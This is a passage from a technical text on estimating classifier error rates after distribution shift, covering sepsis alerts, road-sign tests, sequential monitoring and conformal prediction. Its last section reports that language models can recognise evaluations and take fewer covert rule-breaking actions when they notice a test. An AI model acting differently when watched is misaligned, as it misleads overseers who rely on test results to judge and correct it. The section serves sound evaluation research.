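For example, suppose 90% of all workers would accept a clear image and 50% would accept a doubtful one. Clear images make up 90% of the old collection but only 50% of the candidates for the new one. Ten workers judge each image, and the researchers match images that seven of them accepted. A doubtful image gets exactly seven votes 11.7% of the time and a clear one 5.7% of the time. Among the images with seven votes, about 18% of the old ones and 67% of the new ones are doubtful, even though their measured frequencies are the same.

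After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7 remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. The networks do misclassify more of the new photographs, so the measured drop is correct for that collection. But most of the drop reflects how the researchers selected the images, so the full 11.7 points is not the loss to expect from a fresh sample of similar photographs.

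### The Epic sepsis model

The same problem occurs in hospitals. Epic, an American medical records software company, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%), and 88% of its alerts were false.

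Its accuracy was about 80%, whereas a model that never raised an alert would have reached 93%. The area under the curve (AUC) is more informative. It is the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, and Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

A difference in the share of patients with sepsis can't explain this gap. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so the AUC does too. Either the model's inputs were distributed differently within each class, or the two evaluations used different definitions of sepsis or of a timely prediction.

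Later studies support both explanations. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) found AUCs ranging from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used data from 77,582 stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from cases the doctors had already recognised.

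An alert can still be useful if it prompts people to act. In a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when staff saw the model's alerts and 3.0 hours when they did not. The trial tested the alerts together with the doctors and pharmacists at one hospital, so its result doesn't contradict the low AUCs.

The unlabelled alerts alone would have been a poor guide to the model's accuracy. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. More patients may have had sepsis, or COVID-19 may have caused a similar fever and rapid breathing in patients without sepsis.

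The label-shift correction could not have settled the matter, because the model separates the two classes poorly. With the error rates measured at Michigan, a rise in the share of flagged stays from 18% to 21% would imply that the share with sepsis had risen from 7% to about 25%. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 17% to 20% would produce the same number of alerts with no additional sepsis.

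## Making and checking claims about future use

An assessor needs at least some unlabelled inputs from the new setting to estimate an error rate after a shift, and before release she has none. So a claim about how accurately a classifier will read road signs next winter must include a limit on how far next winter's data can differ from the data she already has. After release, she can check that limit and the error rate as inputs and labels arrive.

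### Two limits on a changing profile

One way to limit the change is by total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the old and new shares. Between the usual and winter profiles, day images lose 20 percentage points, night images gain 12 and snow images gain 8, so the total variation is 0.2. This means that replacing 20% of the usual images would produce the winter mix. In the worst case, the classifier got all the removed images right and gets all the new ones wrong, so

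pmi in winter ≤ 0.66% + 20% ≈ 20.7%.

The other way is to limit how much any kind of input can grow. If p is the old density, q the new one and q(x) ≤ M·p(x) for every input x, then

∫ I(x) q(x) dx ≤ M ∫ I(x) p(x) dx.

Snow images become five times as common in winter and no other condition's share grows as much, so M is 5 and the bound is 5 × 0.66% = 3.3%. The true winter pmi is 2.36%. Both bounds are lower if the assessor also knows the error rate in each condition and assumes that it stays the same.

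| Limit on the change | Bound from the overall pmi | Bound from the three error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of at most 0.2 | 20.7% | 4.6% |
| No share grows more than fivefold | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The growth limit suits very reliable classifiers better than a limit on total variation does. With a pmi of 1 in 10,000, fivefold growth gives a bound of 5 in 10,000, while a total variation of 0.001 gives 11 in 10,000. But the growth limit rules out new inputs, because the probability of an input that never occurred before would have grown by an infinite factor. The assessor can allow for new inputs by adding their largest plausible share to the bound. If she allows 0.1%, a bound of 3.3% rises to 3.4%.

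Past data alone can't justify either limit. Counting day, night and snow images shows only how much those three shares have changed, and the images within a condition may have changed more. If light snow goes from 1.5% of images to 4% and heavy snow from 0.5% to 6%, the share of snow images grows fivefold, but the share of heavy snow grows twelvefold. The total variation measured on the three shares is also only a minimum for the total variation between the old and new images. If a new camera alters every pixel slightly, the latter could be close to 1, even if the classifier's answers stay the same.

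Weather records provide better support. If an assessor has records for 19 winters and no reason to expect the next one to differ in kind, there is a 5% chance that it will be the snowiest of the 20. This argument fails if the climate is changing or the company starts selling cars in Norway. The company can also enforce a limit, for example by selling only in countries whose weather records fall within the stated range.

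*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, proposes a similar requirement. It notes that standard learning theory assumes a single, unchanging distribution and does not hold when the distribution changes. It calls for public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk, which is harm multiplied by probability, below a tolerance for every mix of scenarios in a given range. If night images can make up 15% to 30% of the total and snow images 1% to 10%, the worst mix for the road-sign classifier is the winter one, which has a pmi of 2.36%. The report warns that a model built to withstand every mix may be too conservative to perform well, and suggests combining robustness with adaptation during use.

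### Planning tests for several profiles

If a classifier makes no errors in its tests, there are no measured error rates to reweight. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out what can be concluded from such tests when the profile in use differs from the test profile. They had nuclear protection systems in mind, but the same mathematics applies to a classifier.

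Suppose the assessor runs nᵢ tests on inputs of kind i, all without an error. At 95% confidence, the error rates eᵢ compatible with this result satisfy, to a close approximation,

Σ nᵢeᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.

She wants the highest value of Σ pᵢeᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of kind i in use. Raising eᵢ uses up the allowance of 3 at a rate of nᵢ and adds to the pmi at a rate of pᵢ. The worst case therefore spends the whole allowance on the kind with the largest pᵢ/nᵢ, which gives

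pmi ≤ 3 · max(pᵢ/nᵢ).

If a better road-sign classifier gets all 3,000 test images right (2,400 by day, 540 at night and 60 in snow), the bound for the usual profile is 0.1%. For the winter profile, snow has the largest ratio, and the bound is 3 × 0.10/60 = 0.5%. The assessor can avoid this increase by testing enough images of each kind for its largest plausible share. It takes only 600 more tests to reach 2,400 day, 900 night and 300 snow images, and if the classifier gets them all right, the bound is 0.1% for both profiles and every mixture of them.

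Extra tests matter most for rare kinds. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, only 6 of 3,000 tests cover the rarest of five kinds, which has an expected share of 0.2%. If its real share is ten percentage points higher, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 4%. An older formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.2% for this case, which is far too optimistic. With 300 more tests of the rare kind, the worst bound for a ten-point error in any share is about 0.23%. With 300 more tests of each kind, it stays at 0.1%.

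The method assumes that the tests are independent, that the oracle is perfect, and that the error rate for each kind of input is the same in the tests as in use. An oracle is easy to provide for a nuclear protection system, since the system should shut the reactor down in every simulated incident. For a road-sign classifier, somebody has to label the extra images of signs in snow.

### Confidence from past operation

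Companies often release a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how much future use a record of safe operation can support. They used conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case reasoning described earlier, and focused mainly on driverless vehicles.

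The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have one, its accident rate per trip is unknown. The most damaging rate is high enough to make an accident likely in future but low enough for the system to have got through its past trips. If x is the chance of getting through n trips at that rate, the chance of another kn trips without an accident is

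[P + (1 − P)x¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P)x],

and the method takes the value of x that makes this smallest.

For example, suppose P is 82%, the system has completed n trips without an accident, and the assessor wants to make a claim about the next n trips. The worst x is about 0.48. The accident-free trips have reduced the probability of a dangerous fault from 18% to 9.5%. A system with such a fault has a 52% chance of an accident in the next n trips, so the overall chance of an accident is about 5%. The table shows how far ahead she can look with 95% confidence.

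| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Future operation, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.6 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

Long predictions depend almost entirely on the initial belief, and that belief is the only protection for people who share the road with the first cars. The prediction horizon also covers less calendar time as the fleet grows. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so a prediction covering five times the past operation lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the cars have already been in use.

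Nobody could believe that the road-sign classifier has no faults, so the method is better suited to accidents involving the whole car. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to believe that a driverless car for public roads has no dangerous fault either, so they suggest using confidence in a very low accident rate for a short initial period. If the rate is at most 1 accident in 100 million kilometres, the first million kilometres add an accident risk of no more than 1%.

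Doubt about such a rate can matter more than the rate itself. If an assessor is 90% sure that the probability of an accident per mission is 10⁻⁷, but allows a 10% chance that it is 10⁻², her overall probability of an accident per mission is about 10⁻³ (Strigini, 2025).

The calculation requires future trips to resemble past ones, and Bishop and colleagues note that a single test car can't sample every region where a fleet will drive. One accident also reduces the calculated confidence to zero. They consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning, but the method stops being useful once a fleet is so large that even a safe design will have some accidents.

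### Evidence about an older version

After an update, the old version's record may no longer count as evidence for the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) showed in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that this depends on exactly what the assessor believes about the improvement.

Being 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one isn't enough, because evidence that the old version was reliable can lower that confidence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the old version's probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is 1 in 1,000 and the new version's is 1 in 2,000. She gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that the old pmi is 1 in 100,000 and the update has raised it to 1 in 1,000. She then learns that the old version classified 3,000 inputs without an error. This makes it more likely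 that the old version was excellent, which is the case in which the update made the classifier worse. Her confidence that the new pmi is 1 in 2,000 falls from 90% to about 32%.

The problem disappears if the assessor is 90% confident in the improvement regardless of how good the old version was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. Even then, an unlimited record of success with the old version gives at most 90% confidence in the new one in the worst case, because the remaining 10% is doubt about whether the update worked. Testing the new version can raise that confidence. In one version of the calculation, the assessor requires a pmi below 1 in 1,000 and expects 1 in 10,000 if the update worked. After 1,000 new inputs without an error, her confidence rises from 90% to about 96%.

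The condition is plausible when developers add an independent safety monitor that can only stop dangerous actions. Unless the designers made a mistake, the improved system then fails only on inputs where the old one also failed. A retrained classifier may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly.

To compare a retrained classifier with the old version, the assessor can run both on recent unlabelled images and label only those on which they disagree. The images must not have been used in the retraining. On the other images, both versions are right or both are wrong. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 100,000 images. The old version was right on 100 of these, the new one on 180, and neither on 20. The new version makes 80 fewer errors, so its pmi on the 100,000 images is 0.08 percentage points lower. If the old pmi was 0.66%, the new one is 0.58%.

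### Changed inputs and changed error rates

After release, the assessor can monitor either the inputs or the errors. A change in the inputs can be detected before anyone labels them. About 40 independent images are enough to detect a rise in the share of snowy images from 2% to 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Detecting the resulting rise in the error rate, from 0.66% to 2.36%, takes about 240 labelled images by the usual approximation, or about 285 under an exact plan that raises the alarm at five errors. Smaller rises take far more labels to detect, about 1,200 for a doubling to 1.32% and 4,100 for a rise to 1%.

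If each condition's error rate has stayed the same, the assessor can calculate the new pmi from the conditions' new shares without waiting for more errors. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-related machine learning, keeps a separate failure probability for each situation and updates it as field evidence arrives.

But a test for changed inputs can't show whether the change matters. It may raise an alarm over a harmless new camera and miss a change in the meaning of a sign. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, tried to make such alarms more relevant by comparing how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions on old and new data. A change in a feature that the model ignores then doesn't raise an alarm. He reports that this method detects changes in the model's behaviour more sensitively than comparing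 the inputs does. However, the contributions depend only on the model and the inputs, so they stay the same when only the right answers change.

When there are few labels, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a classifier is still reliable. If a monitor checks 50 labelled images and raises an alarm at two errors, its false-alarm rate is about 4%, but it misses a rise in the error rate from 0.66% to 2.36% two times in three. The label-free test by Pouget and colleagues returns "inconclusive" when it has too little data, so that result can't be mistaken for evidence of reliability. They consider the test's estimates easier to trust if the new population is a subgroup of the old one, such as borrowers with short credit histories, because developers can then calibrate the estimates for many subgroups in advance.

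### Checking after every label

An assessor who runs a separate test each month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing the same growing dataset every day also raises this risk. Sequential tests keep the total risk below a chosen limit, even if she checks after every label.

A simple one starts with a score of 1. To detect a rise from 0.66% to 2.36%, she multiplies the score by 2.36/0.66 = 3.58 after each error and by 97.64/99.34 = 0.983 after each correct answer. If the error rate is still 0.66%, the average multiplier is

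0.0066 × 3.58 + 0.9934 × 0.983 = 1.

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So if the assessor raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long she continues. If the error rate is 2.36% from the start, the alarm comes after about 260 labels on average.

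Detection takes much longer if the error rate rises later, because the score shrinks before the rise. After 2,000 labels at an error rate of 0.66%, the score is typically so low that detecting the rise would take about 1,600 more labels. A common remedy, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With these resets, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the assessor chooses how often she can accept one. If she sets the alarm at a score of 1,000, she will label at least 1,000 images on average before a false alarm, and detecting a real rise to 2.36% will take at most about 560 labels on average.

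These guarantees hold only if the results are independent and the true starting rate is at most 0.66%. If that figure came from a small test, she should use its upper confidence bound instead, which makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. She must also choose the images to label at random, because the error rate among images that drivers complain about will be much higher from the start.

### Labels that arrive late

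Suppose a fleet supplies 10,000 images a day, the assessor sends ten of them each day for labelling, and the labels take 30 days to arrive. If the error rate rises to 2.36%, collecting 240 labels after the rise takes 54 days. By then, the classifier has made about 9,200 more errors than it would have made at the old rate. Labelling 100 images a day would shorten the wait to just over 32 days, but no change to the sampling can bring it below 30.

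Some labels can never be observed because the system has changed the outcome. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or intervenes. If it allows the movement, later recordings can show whether that was right. If it brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. An assessor has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted, so the label depends on the simulation.

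Salako and Muhammad also studied logs that record each error a safety monitor makes, but not whether it was a missed danger or a needless intervention. They found that an assessor using such logs can dangerously overestimate the monitor's reliability, even when trying to be cautious. Their calculations assume that the labels are right, so errors in the simulations would add further uncertainty.

### Sets of answers instead of one

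Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible labels. For each labelled calibration input, the assessor calculates a score that is high when the classifier assigns the right label a low probability. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 90%, she takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The chance that the set contains the right label is at least 90%, provided the new input comes from the same population as the calibration inputs.

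This guarantee concerns coverage, not the error rate. A set containing both "30" and "80" counts as a success if either is right, although a car can't obey both. Coverage does limit errors when the set contains only one label. If coverage is 99% and 60% of inputs get a single label, that label can be wrong for at most 1% of all inputs, or about 1.7% of the inputs with a single label.

The 90% is also an average. In winter, when snow makes up 10% of the images, prediction sets that include the right label for every image without snow and miss it for every snow image would still reach 90%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to spread the coverage more evenly. The method needs a small labelled sample from the new population. It uses one part to train a second model, the audit model,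 to predict when the old classifier is right, and the other part to set the threshold. With two classes, if the classifier answers "tumour" and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the method uses probabilities of 70% for a tumour and 30% for a healthy scan.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue images, 90% of them from the hospital where the classifier had been trained and 10% from another. With between 200 and 2,000 labelled images, all the methods reached 90% coverage overall, but standard conformal prediction fell well short of that on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of these images without making the prediction sets much larger.

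One version also guarantees coverage for inputs on which the classifier is actually unreliable, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the audit model puts more inputs in the wrong group. If these unreliable inputs make up 10% of the total and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs, their guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 68%. The method needs a labelled sample from the shifted population, despite the words "unknown distribution shift" in the title, so it can't support a claim made before release. Zhou and colleagues leave shifts that continue during use to future work.

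### People who respond to the classifier

Some changes happen because the classifier is in use, so data from before its release can't show them. For example, suppose a bank's classifier misses 5% of the most common kind of fraud and 60% of a rarer kind. If the rarer kind makes up 10% of cases, the classifier misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5% of fraud. Once criminals notice which kind succeeds more often, they may switch to it entirely, and the classifier would then miss 60%. The growth limit gives no useful bound here, because the rarer kind's share would have grown tenfold, and ten times 10.5% is more than 100%.

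When a classifier faces an adversary, the assessor needs to know the highest error rate among all the kinds of input the adversary can produce with the resources they are willing to use, rather than the average error rate over past inputs. Random testing is poorly suited to finding this rate. If only one input in a billion would deceive the classifier, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of including one, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Robustness tests and deliberate searches for errors are more relevant, although a failed search shows only that one method with one budget found no errors.

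People without hostile intentions also adapt to a classifier. Doctors who trust an alert may order fewer tests of their own, and job applicants may copy phrases that a screening program favours. Releasing the classifier to a random selection of hospitals or customers first would reveal some of these effects, because the assessor could compare people who use it with people who don't. But a small trial can't show what happens once everybody knows how the classifier works.

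### Models that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently when it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In 2015, American regulators said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More tests of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of emissions during testing without showing what the cars emitted on the road.

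Language models can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its score is not a reliable guide to current models.

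Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test than when it did not. This is a reason to distrust low rates of misconduct in obvious tests, but it doesn't show that the models make fewer ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a document, when they recognise a test.

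To correct a reliability estimate, an assessor would need to know how often the model takes an input for a test, both in tests and in use, and its error rate in each case. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% when the model takes an input for a test and 2% otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real inputs for tests, then

error rate in tests = 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%,

error rate in use = 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.81%.

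If the error rate were the same with and without recognition, recognition would not affect the estimate, however often it happened. An AUC for recognition therefore doesn't measure how wrong a reliability figure is.

Making tests more realistic reduces the difference, but the assessor can't be sure she has removed every clue. She can avoid the problem by having people label a random sample of answers the model has already given in real use, because nobody had chosen which inputs to check when the model answered them. This works only after release, when any errors in the sample have already reached users.
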